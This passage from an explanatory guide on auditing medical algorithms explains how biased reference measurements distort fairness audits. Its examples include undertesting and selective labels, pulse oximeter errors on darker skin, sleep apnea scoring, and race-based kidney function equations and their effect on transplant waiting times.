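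Before matching, the gap in blood count testing at the Boston hospital was 9 percentage points, so differences in age, sex, complaint and urgency account for most of it. The nurses' urgency scores could be biased, but the results were similar without them. If testing in ordinary clinics follows the same pattern, differences of one or two points are probably too small to explain the health gaps that Obermeyer and colleagues found. But these small differences show that an auditor cannot assume laboratory data always miss the same group.

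### Replacing an expert's grade with the patient's report

Sometimes the patient's own report is the better proxy. Two of the researchers who examined the care-management algorithm later worked with colleagues on knee osteoarthritis, using data from 4,172 patients. Black patients reported pain that was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on a five-level scale developed in the 1950s from studies of white British populations. Among patients with the same grade, the racial gap in pain was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap.

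The remaining gap could come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from damage that is visible on the X-ray but that the grade does not capture. To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray, and tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the racial gap was 6.1 points, so the network's predictions accounted for 43% of the full gap. They also accounted for more of the gap between income groups (32%, against 16% for the grade) and between education groups (30% against 8%).

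Reported pain is a proxy too, and stress could affect it. The network received only the X-ray, which limits this problem because it could predict only the part of the pain that was related to something in the image. But the network might have recognised Black patients' X-rays and predicted more pain for them without finding anything wrong with their knees. The researchers checked this by looking within racial groups, where the network still predicted pain better than the grade did.

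An audit that used the radiologist's grade as its reference would have counted many of the network's extra findings in Black patients as mistakes. This could affect treatment, since patients with higher grades are more likely to have knee replacements. The researchers estimated that 11% of Black patients' knees had both severe pain and a severe grade, which could make them candidates for surgery. The figure rose to 22% when they used the network's measure of severity instead, but nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from an operation. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used.

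### When some people have no outcome

Even a well-chosen label can be missing for many people, the selective labels problem described earlier. Counting untested people as healthy can distort a comparison between groups, and so can leaving them out, though in a different way.

Two hypothetical groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people. In each group, 60 of the 200 people with obvious symptoms are ill, as are 40 of the 800 with vague symptoms. Doctors test everyone with obvious symptoms. Among people with vague symptoms, they test a random half in group A but only a random eighth in group B. The test is always right. A model flags everyone with obvious symptoms and nobody else, so it works equally well in both groups.

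| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 600 | 300 |
| Cases found | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| True sensitivity | 60 / 100 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| Observed sensitivity | 60 / 80 = 75% | 60 / 65 = 92% |
| True false positive rate | 140 / 900 = 16% | 140 / 900 = 16% |
| Observed false positive rate, counting untested people as healthy | 140 / 920 = 15% | 140 / 935 = 15% |
| Observed false positive rate, leaving untested people out | 140 / 520 = 27% | 140 / 235 = 60% |

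The model seems better at finding illness in group B because doctors there found fewer of the cases that the model misses. Leaving out untested people doesn't change the sensitivity, and it makes the model's false alarm rate look much higher in group B, because most healthy people there were never tested.

The missing tests can also affect the next model. If a developer records untested people as healthy, 2.5% of people with vague symptoms in group A and 0.6% in group B will appear to be ill, although the true figure is 5% in both. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn to give people in group B lower scores. If doctors then use the scores to decide whom to test, they will test even fewer people in group B and find even fewer cases.

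Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, describe this feedback loop and work out when it harms a model. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for a difference in those rates among people at the same risk. Doctors who test two groups at the same rate may still be undertesting one of them if it is sicker.

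In their simulations, they trained models on labels that recorded untested people as healthy, then measured how well the models ranked patients against the true labels. Undertesting created no gap between groups if the groups had the same characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics, because the model then had no way to treat them differently. Groups A and B in the invented example meet these conditions, yet the audit still showed a 17-point gap in sensitivity. Undertesting can therefore distort an audit even when it has not created a gap in the model's true performance.

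When one group had a higher risk, undertesting that group widened the gap in the models' performance. Undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect, since it had fewer cases to miss. Gaps also grew when the same symptoms meant different risks in the two groups, as may happen with heart attacks in women and men. Chang and colleagues assumed that doctors test everyone above a certain risk and a few others at random, and say it is unclear how closely real testing follows this pattern.

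They also looked at hospital records that many developers use to train medical models. Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. These rates were not adjusted for how ill the patients were, so they do not show that Black patients were undertested. The matched comparison of emergency visits came two years later.

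#### Correcting for who was tested

In the invented example, an auditor can correct the sensitivity estimates by weighting. Each tested person with vague symptoms counts as two people in group A and eight in group B, so the 20 and 5 recorded cases become 40 and 40, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60% in both groups. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weights of this kind with a model that predicts the missing outcomes, a combination designed to give the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct. But the estimate for group B is very uncertain because it counts five cases as 40, and the weights are right only if the data include everything that influenced the decision to test.

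Doctors usually know things that are not in the data. Suppose 5% of patients with normal-looking heart tracings have a heart condition that does not show on a tracing. Doctors test half of those who have the condition, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the others. About 34% of the tested patients will have the condition, but fewer than 3% of the untested ones will. A model trained on the tested patients can therefore learn that a normal tracing is a sign of danger.

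Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found signs of this in emergency patients. They adapted three models that read heart tracings to predict which patients would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed. That outcome was available only for patients who had catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among those patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For untested patients, the researchers used major heart problems or death within 30 days as a substitute outcome, and the models scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

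The substitute is imperfect because a missed blockage does not always cause a heart problem within a month, and some heart problems have other causes. The choice of label also mattered. Models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on a tracing scored between 0.68 and 0.71 among untested patients, while a model trained on unstable angina, which may leave the tracing normal, scored 0.31. The three models would have passed an audit confined to tested patients. The study did not compare demographic groups, but the size of this error could differ between them if doctors rely on different unrecorded information about each group.

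Treatment can also remove outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy*, a 2026 case study on predicting neurological recovery, points out that treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. The researchers score the model in the usual way on cases where the outcome is certain. For the rest, they ask experts to judge what would have happened, and those judgments may have biases of their own.

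Where testing is safe and affordable, an auditor can estimate how many cases were missed by testing a random sample of the people doctors did not test. In the invented group B, 700 people went untested and 35 of them were ill. Testing 200 of the 700 at random would find about ten cases, which the auditor could scale up to an estimate of about 35.

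## Checking an instrument against a better one: pulse oximeters

An auditor can measure the same people with both the usual instrument and a more accurate one to see how far off the usual one is in each group. Pulse oximeters suit this check because intensive care staff already take arterial blood from many patients several times a day.

### How an oximeter calculates a reading

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs more red light when it has no oxygen attached and more infrared light when it does. An oximeter sends red (660 nanometres) and infrared (940 nanometres) light through the fingertip and measures how much of each reaches the other side. Skin, bone and veins absorb a steady amount, but each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so part of the absorption rises and falls with the pulse. For each wavelength, the device divides the pulsing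 part of the signal by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared result to get a ratio, *R*.

The device converts *R* into oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. Textbooks approximate the conversion with a straight line:

**Saturation = 110 − 25 × *R***

A ratio of 0.60 gives a reading of 95% and 0.56 gives 96%, so an error of about 7% in the ratio moves the reading by one point. Manufacturers find the real curve through experiments in which volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers compare the ratio with the oxygen saturation of their arterial blood. If most of the volunteers have light skin, the curve will fit light skin best.

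Melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs a steady amount of light, so dividing by the steady part of the signal should cancel its effect. Some effect remains, and a common explanation is that the red light covers a band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The light that reaches the blood then has a slightly longer average wavelength than the one the curve is based on. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this longer red light, which lowers *R* and raises the reading. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, a review, includes a simulation in which the width of the band affected the size of a device's bias. If this explanation is right, the error should grow as saturation falls, because more of the haemoglobin then has no oxygen.

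### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

Laboratory researchers reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, the same group later found that the error was largest when the true saturation was below 80%.

The problem became widely known in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an analysis of hospital records that paired oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, which many doctors would find acceptable, the arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients' tests and 3.6% of white patients' tests. In a second set of records, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

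Other researchers found the same pattern, usually with smaller differences. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive-care patients in which 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had hidden low oxygen. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found a gap outside intensive care too, on the ordinary wards of US veterans' hospitals.

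Most of these studies pooled readings from many makes of oximeter, an objection raised in the Masimo paper, so they cannot show which devices are at fault. They also measure how often the true value was low among people with a given reading. Like the predictive value of the heart test, this rate depends partly on how common low oxygen is in each group. If an oximeter misses 20% of people with low oxygen in both groups and never gives a false alarm, 2.2% of the people with reassuring readings will have low oxygen in a group where 10% of people have it, and 4.8% in a group where 20% do. To isolate the device's error, researchers have to compare readings from people in each group who have the same arterial saturation.

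### The EXAKT study

Martin and colleagues made that comparison in the EXAKT study. During the covid-19 pandemic, the National Health Service in England gave people fingertip oximeters to monitor themselves at home. The researchers tested five of the models on 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive-care units between June 2022 and August 2024. They deliberately recruited more people with darker skin than a random sample would contain.

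The patients already had a tube in an artery for routine blood samples. Just before taking a sample, staff put two study oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, recorded them and drew the blood. A co-oximeter, which measures the light absorption of the blood sample, gave the reference value. Staff repeated this over 24 hours for each patient, and the study collected 5,656 blood measurements and 11,018 pairs of readings. Doctors did not use the study oximeters to make decisions, so an error in a study reading could not influence who had a blood test, as can happen in ordinary hospital records.

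At the same arterial saturation, all five models gave higher readings on darker skin. The average difference between a typical patient with dark skin and a typical patient with light skin was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

The guidance for home users was to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower. The researchers calculated how often each model read above 94% when arterial saturation was 92% or lower, in which case a person at home would have had no warning.

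| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Missed low oxygen, lowest of the five models | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Missed low oxygen, highest of the five models | 26.9% | 62.2% |

The gap between dark and light skin ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points, and the miss rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. False alarms were less common on dark skin with every model.

All the models also tended to read too high when the true saturation was low and too low when it was high. The higher readings on dark skin made the error worse at low saturation, but could bring the reading closer to the truth at high saturation. Martin and colleagues therefore say it is too simple to call oximeters less accurate on dark skin. But the readings tended to be worse at separating people with low oxygen from everyone else when the skin was darker, so a different cut-off for darker skin would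 probably not remove the whole problem.

### Why a small shift causes many missed cases

The regulators' usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy is the root mean square error. It takes the difference between each reading and its arterial value, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. For a group of readings at one true saturation, this is the same as:

**Root mean square error = √(offset² + scatter²)**

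The offset is the average error, and the scatter is the standard deviation of the errors. If the scatter is 3 points, raising the offset from 1 to 2 points increases the root-mean-square error only from 3.2 to 3.6 points.

The invented example below shows how such a shift can leave the accuracy measure unchanged yet cause many missed cases. An oximeter has a scatter of 3 points and reads one point higher on darker skin. In each group, 16% of the measurements come from patients with a true saturation of 91% and the rest from patients at 97%. The 16% matches the share of blood measurements in EXAKT that were 92% or lower.

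| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading when the true value is 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Missed cases (reading above 94%) | 25% | 37% |
| Average reading when the true value is 97% | 96% | 97% |
| False alarms (reading of 94% or lower) | 25% | 16% |
| Root mean square error, all readings | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The readings of the patients with low oxygen cluster around an average close to the 94% threshold, so a one-point shift moves a large share of them across it. The root mean square error doesn't show this change because most of the patients have high saturation, and for them the same shift cancels the device's tendency to read too low. An auditor who relied on this measure would conclude that the device was slightly more accurate on darker skin.

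EXAKT found the same thing in real devices. The root mean square error depended mainly on scatter and showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, but miss rates differed several-fold between skin tones.

### Measuring skin tone

EXAKT staff measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer, a handheld instrument that shines light on the skin and analyses what comes back. They took four readings on the back of the hand. The researchers used two of the instrument's values, lightness (*L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and yellowness (*b*), to calculate the individual typology angle:

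**Angle = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*)**

Skin with a lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. At the same yellowness, a lightness of 35 gives an angle of −45°, which counts as dark. The study's categories run from very light (55° and above) to dark (below −30°), but the main analysis used the angle itself, so the results did not depend on the category boundaries.

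Race would have been a much rougher guide to skin tone. The hospital records listed 232 white patients, but only 111 of all 903 patients had skin in the light or very light categories, so at least 121 of the white patients had intermediate or darker skin. The records also listed 177 Black patients, but only 150 patients of any ethnicity were in the dark category, so at least 27 of the Black patients were not in it. A comparison by race would mix people with different skin tones in each group, which usually understates the effect of skin tone.

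The mixing is also a reason not to correct readings by race, because subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would overcorrect some people and undercorrect others. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) reports that oximeters read too high by an average of 2.60 points for Black patients, 2.47 for Asian patients and 1.71 overall. The difference between racial groups also grew as the reading fell, so no single correction would be right for readings of both 96% and 88%.

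Earlier studies may also disagree partly because researchers judged skin tone subjectively. Martin and colleagues cite two studies that did so, one of 394 intensive-care patients that found larger errors on darker skin and one of 400 hospital patients that found no effect.

The spectrophotometer is more consistent, but no gold standard exists for skin tone. The angle depends on which part of the body staff measure, and the back of the hand may differ from the fingertip, where the oximeter's light passes through.

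### Designing the comparison

An auditor who suspects that a reference is biased can copy much of the EXAKT design, including for instruments other than oximeters.

The two measurements should come from the same person at nearly the same moment. A very ill patient's oxygen can change within minutes, so a ten-minute gap between the oximeter reading and the blood test adds error unrelated to the device. If one group's blood tests take longer to arrange, the delay can also look like a difference in the oximeter's accuracy between groups.

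The group variable should be as close as possible to the cause of the error. For oximeters, the cause is skin pigment. For a laboratory test it might be muscle mass or diet, and for a questionnaire it might be the language spoken at home. Race can still be worth recording, because it may be linked to differences in care that skin tone does not capture.

Oversampling gives the smaller group enough cases to support a conclusion. About 17% of EXAKT patients had dark skin. If their share of the low readings was similar, they contributed roughly 150 of the 891 blood measurements at 92% or below. If only 3% of patients had had dark skin, they would have contributed about 27. With 27 measurements, a miss rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 8 for 150 measurements. Both real margins are wider because each patient contributed several measurements. Oversampling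 doesn't distort the results for each group, but an auditor who wants an average for the whole population has to weight the groups back to their true sizes.

Each device should have its own results, including the average error as well as the miss rate and false alarm rate at the cut-offs people use to make decisions. The five models in EXAKT differed so much that a typical result for "oximeters" would describe none of them well.

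### What the arterial reference can get wrong

Arterial blood tests are done mainly on people ill enough to need them. Patients in intensive care often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which worsens the error linked to skin tone. EXAKT may therefore overstate the problem for people who use the same devices at home. It also tested cheap home oximeters, not hospital monitors. Martin and colleagues mention a recent study of a hospital oximeter that found considerable overestimation on darker skin, but it had only 12 patients.

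Only 95 of the 5,656 blood measurements were below 88%, so the estimates of how often the devices missed very low oxygen are imprecise, though they tended to rise with darker skin.

Blood analysis can report oxygen saturation in two ways. Functional saturation is the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, counting only haemoglobin that can carry it. Fractional saturation also counts haemoglobin that cannot, for instance because carbon monoxide from smoking has attached to it. In EXAKT, the typical patient had 1.2% of haemoglobin bound to carbon monoxide and another 0.7% chemically altered, so a functional saturation of 96% would correspond to a fractional saturation of about 94%. EXAKT used functional saturation. An auditor who mistakenly took fractional values from hospital records would add nearly two points to the oximeter's apparent error, which is more than the effect of skin tone.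 If one group smoked more, the mistake would also create a false difference between groups.

A co-oximeter also makes random errors, so a few patients with a true saturation of 93% will appear to have 92%. Skin pigment has no obvious way to affect a blood sample outside the body, so these errors are probably similar in all groups. As with any imperfect reference, they can still distort a comparison of miss rates if low oxygen is more common in one group.

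### When the reading becomes part of another reference

Oximeter errors can also affect diagnoses that depend on oximeters, such as sleep apnea. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe shallowly during the night, and doctors grade its severity by the number of these events per hour. Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, describe two rules for counting shallow breathing events. Under the 4% rule, airflow must drop by 30% and the oximeter must record a 4% fall in saturation. The 3% rule requires a 3% fall or a brief arousal in the brain recording. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, and many private insurers accept only the 4% rule.

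Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, identified breathing events from airflow alone in two long-running US health studies, then checked how many met the 4% oxygen criterion. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that the proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity from the heart's response to each event, they found no comparable racial difference.

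The effect can be large enough to change a diagnosis. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have 20 airflow events an hour, and 80% of the white patient's events meet the oxygen criterion. The white patient scores 16, above the usual threshold of 15 for moderate sleep apnea. If the proportion is 21% lower for the Black patient, that patient scores 12.6 and is classed as mild, despite having the same number of airflow events.

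A constant offset cannot explain this result. If an oximeter always read one point too high, the recorded fall from the start of an event to its lowest point would still be correct. But if the error grows as saturation drops, the recorded fall is too small. For example, if saturation falls from 96% to 91%, and the oximeter is accurate at 96% but reads 1.5 points too high at 91%, it records a fall of 3.5 points instead of five, and the event isn't counted. An auditor who checked only the average error would not have predicted this problem.

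Azarbarzin's team did not compare the oximeters with arterial blood. Black participants may really have had smaller falls in oxygen, perhaps because of differences in weight or lung volume, and airflow and heart rate cannot rule that out. The later outcomes make a measurement problem more likely. In both studies, severity based on heart rate was significantly associated with cardiovascular events or death in Black participants, while severity based on oxygen was not. A small sample can also produce a weak association, so this evidence favours the heart-rate measure but is not conclusive.

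Subramanian and colleagues expected patients with darker skin to qualify for treatment less often under the 4% rule than under the 3% rule, but in their records from an urban hospital, the choice of rule affected diagnoses differently by sex but not by race. This finding is compatible with the Boston result, despite the apparent conflict, because both rules use the oximeter and a comparison between them can miss an error they share. The Boston researchers could detect the difference because they compared the oxygen criterion with measurements that don't depend on an oximeter.

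### AI models that use oximeter readings

An oximeter reading can be the label that a model learns to predict, an input to the model, or both.

*Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer*, the source of the breathing model described earlier, uses pulse oximeter readings as labels. It points out that breathing and radio signals have no inherent bias related to skin colour, but the labels do. Suppose the oximeter reads one point too high for the 20% of training subjects who have dark skin and is correct for everyone else, and the breathing signal gives no clue to skin colour. The model will learn the average error and read about 0.2 points too high for everyone. Measured against the oximeter, it will seem to read 0.8 points too low for people with dark skin, although it is closer to the truth for them than the oximeter is.

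A model that could detect skin colour and copied the hypothetical oximeter in the table above would score perfectly against that oximeter in both groups, but would miss 25% of low-oxygen cases in patients with lighter skin and 37% in patients with darker skin. A modest number of arterial samples from each group would distinguish these possibilities.

When a model takes the oximeter reading as an input, the audit's result depends on how the outcome is determined. If the outcome is death in hospital, the oximeter's error does not affect the reference, so the audit will show any performance gap the error causes. If the outcome is "respiratory failure" and its definition includes an oximeter reading, the input and the reference share the same error, and the audit may show no gap. An auditor therefore has to check which instruments the outcome's definition relies on.

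The evidence that oximeter bias changes treatment is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, studied whether errors in oximeter readings led doctors to put Black and white patients on ventilators at different rates. Race can be linked to ventilation for many other reasons, such as how ill patients are when they arrive, so they used a causal method to isolate the effect of race that comes through measurement error. They found that this effect was minimal. Intensive-care doctors also have blood tests and other signs, so the result may not apply to a ward, a home or an algorithm that uses only oximeter readings.

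*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in the clinical effects of low blood oxygen that oximeters miss. The studies were few and used different methods, but they fairly consistently showed worse outcomes for patients with this condition. Even if intensive care doctors compensate for the oximeter's error, it matters to an auditor because scoring a model against oximeter readings does not correct for it.

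### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed stricter tests for oximeters in January 2025. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), would replace guidance from 2013 and would not be legally binding even if finalized.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | At least 10 | At least 150 |
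| Skin tone | At least two people with dark skin | At least a quarter of participants in each of three skin-tone groups |
| How to assess skin tone | No specified measurement | A ten-shade colour chart, the Monk Skin Tone scale, and an objective measurement |

MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports these numbers. Martin and colleagues add that the draft asks for 20 to 24 paired measurements from each participant, while the current international standard for oximeters requires only ten people and sets no rule on skin tone.

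The draft keeps the root mean square error but adds limits on how much the average error may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues think these limits may be too loose. In the saturation range they studied, a device would pass if its average error varied by no more than 1.5 percentage points across 100° of the skin-tone angle. That is near the largest variation they found, and the devices in EXAKT had large differences in miss rates. A limit on the miss rate at common decision thresholds would address the problem more directly, but it would need more participants with low oxygen.

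The FDA had not completed the guidance by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the agency had put it on the second-tier list for fiscal year 2027, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Guidance on AI-enabled devices was on the top-priority list.

A final version would mainly affect new oximeters. Hospital records, which developers use to train and test models, will contain readings from older devices for years. Few of these records are likely to include a measurement of skin tone, so an auditor who wants to know how far off the readings are will usually have to collect some paired measurements.

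## Choosing a reference when the equation uses race: kidney and lung function

An auditor who uses a kidney or lung result as a reference has to choose between an equation that includes the patient's race and one that does not. For kidney function, the auditor can see how far off each equation is by comparing its estimates with a more direct measurement. For lung function, no measurement can determine which equation is right, because the equation predicts how much air the patient would blow out if their lungs were healthy.

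### Estimating kidney function from a blood test

The glomerular filtration rate is the volume of fluid, in millilitres, that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a guide from the US government's kidney research institute, gives an average estimate of 116 for people in their twenties and 75 for people aged 70 or more. A rate that stays below 60 is a usual sign of chronic kidney disease.

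Measuring the kidneys' filtration rate takes several hours. Staff inject a substance that the kidneys remove, then take blood or urine samples to see how quickly it leaves the body. Laboratories usually estimate the rate from the level of creatinine in one blood sample instead. Muscles constantly produce this waste product, and failing kidneys clear it more slowly, so its level in the blood rises. But a muscular person has more creatinine than a slight person with equally good kidneys. The equations use age and sex to account for some of this difference.

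Until 2021 the standard equations also used race. In the research data, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. The 2009 equation from the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) therefore multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle, which Word In Black (2026) calls an incorrect assumption. Whatever caused the average difference, the multiplier applied it to every Black patient, regardless of muscle mass.

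For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the equations are as follows (^ means "to the power of"):

**2009: 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age, then × 1.159 if Black**

**2021: 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age**

Take two 50-year-old men, one Black and one white, who both have a creatinine of 3.6.

| | Black patient | White patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 21.4 | 18.5 |
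| 2021 equation | 19.7 | 19.7 |

In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their filtration rate falls to about 20. Under the 2009 equation, the white man qualified, but the Black man would not have qualified until his creatinine reached about 3.8.

### Testing the equations against measured filtration

CKD-EPI made the 2021 equation by refitting the 2009 data, from 8,254 people, without race as a variable. It then tested the old and new equations on 4,050 other people whose filtration rate had been measured, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median error in each group. A plus sign means the estimate was too high.

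| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| 2009 creatinine, multiplier left out | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| 2021 creatinine, no race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |
| 2012 creatinine and cystatin C, with race | +2.5 | +0.6 | 1.9 |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, no race | −0.1 | +2.9 | 3.0 |
| 2012 cystatin C alone, no race | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

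The 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by 3.7 mL/min/1.73 m². Some hospitals responded by leaving out its race multiplier, which produced an underestimate of 7.1 instead. The 2021 equation, which omits race, underestimates kidney function for Black patients and overestimates it for everyone else. Both changes more than doubled the difference in error between the two groups.

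The researchers also varied the weight given to Black participants when fitting the equation, from none of the data to all of it. This changed the error in each group but not the gap between the groups. If creatinine is the only blood marker and race is left out, developers can choose how the groups share the error but cannot eliminate it.

Adding a second marker reduces the gap. Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys also filter, and its level depends less on muscle. The 2021 equation that uses both markers has a gap of 3.0, about the same as the old creatinine equation that included race. Cystatin C alone has the smallest gap, but its estimates scatter more. They were within 30% of the measured rate for 85% of Black participants, compared with 91% for the equation that uses both markers.

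The second measure of accuracy is the share of estimates within 30%. Switching from the 2009 to the 2021 creatinine equation raised this share from 85.1% to 87.2% for Black participants and lowered it from 89.5% to 86.5% for others, so the groups ended up almost equal. An auditor who reported only this measure would conclude that the new equation had closed the gap, while one who reported only the median error would conclude that it had widened the gap.

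NIDDK considers the remaining bias acceptable for routine decisions. It recommends using both markers where possible, especially when a result is close to a cut-off. But if the 2021 creatinine estimate is the reference, a model that predicted the measured rate perfectly would appear to be 3.6 too high for Black patients and 3.9 too low for others.

### How exact the measured rate is

The measured rate also has errors. The traditional gold standard is inulin, a plant sugar that staff infuse continuously while they collect urine. *Gold Standard GFR measurement and GFR estimation in pediatric oncology* says that the classical inulin test is no longer available, so researchers can show how the newer methods differ but not which is best. It cites a meta-analysis of 1,367 older paired measurements that found several of these methods accurate enough to replace inulin.

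Reference tests that are accurate enough to use can still disagree. *Accuracy-Based Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment by Plasma Iohexol Clearance* reports that tests using iothalamate give results 10–15% higher than tests using iohexol, though both are newer substances. At a rate of 60 ml/min, that is a difference of 6 to 9 ml/min, which is larger than most of the errors in the table. CKD-EPI developed its equations with iothalamate, and its validation data included iohexol and other methods.

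When the CKD-EPI researchers adjusted for these differences in method, the 2009 equation no longer overestimated kidney function in Black participants and instead underestimated it in everyone else. The gap between the groups stayed the same, so the evidence that the equation was biased differently for the two groups is stronger than the evidence about which group's estimates were wrong.

A person's filtration rate also varies from day to day. *The eGFR-C study* cites estimates of this variation between 5.5% and 11.6%, so someone whose rate averages 60 could easily measure 56 one week and 64 the next. This variation largely averages out in a comparison of groups.

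Shortcuts in the reference test may cause errors that don't average out. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a British study, staff took the last blood sample four hours after the injection. Stopping too early can overestimate the filtration rate in people with poor kidney function. The researchers saw no sign of this, and thought a seven-hour test would have put off volunteers. If another study did overestimate these rates, its average error would be larger in whichever group had more people with poor kidney function.

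### Who changed category

CKD-EPI also applied the equations to 4,563 adults from a US health survey to estimate how many Americans would fall below a rate of 60.

| Equation | Black adults below 60 | Non-Black adults below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| 2021 creatinine, no race | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C, no race | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Under the 2009 equation, low filtration was slightly less common among Black adults than among other adults. Under the 2021 creatinine equation, it was much more common among Black adults. Under the equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C, it was about equally common in the two groups. If a hospital's model flagged 7% of each group, an auditor using the 2021 creatinine estimates would suspect that the model was missing Black patients, while an auditor using either of the other equations would see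 little wrong.

Under the 2021 creatinine equation, the number of people counted as having chronic kidney disease, including those with lasting protein in the urine, rose by about 620,000 among Black adults and fell by about 3.2 million among non-Black adults. Most of the people who changed category were therefore not Black, although public discussion has mostly been about Black patients.

A new category does not always lead to different care. Marika Cusick, who led a study of the change in more than 547,000 patients, notes in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors do not base decisions on the estimate alone. The transplant list is different because it uses a fixed cut-off.

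### Transplant waiting time

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that the race multiplier could delay when Black patients reached the cut-off of 20. If the 50-year-old man's rate was falling by 2 ml/min a year, he would lose about ten months of waiting time because of the difference of 1.7 between the two equations.

The US transplant network banned race-based estimates for new listings from 27 July 2022, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. The ban did not help people already on the list. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which has run the network, announced in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* that from 5 January 2023 hospitals would have to look for Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the old equation, and backdate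 it.

Researchers in Boston studied the policy's results in 181,314 transplant candidates. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, totalling 51,061 years. The median was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4, so some people had lost far more time than the median. After the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then slowly declined. The rate among other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began. The study was not a randomised trial, but a general increase in transplants would probably have raised the rate in both groups.

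Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit, and 7,484 of those who did had a transplant during the study, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the research, suggested that some people had no earlier blood test to recalculate because they learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. He also suggested that some hospitals had more staff to search for old results, which may be in another hospital's records. An auditor who recalculates an old reference will also find results missing, and the people without them may be those who had the least care.

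### Lawsuits and uneven adoption

At least ten people have sued UNOS over the multiplier since 2023, according to Word In Black. Dexter Welch sued UNOS and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. He claimed that the multiplier inflated the estimate of his kidney function and kept him off the waiting list when he first qualified, according to the court's opinion, published by FindLaw. He relied partly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money.

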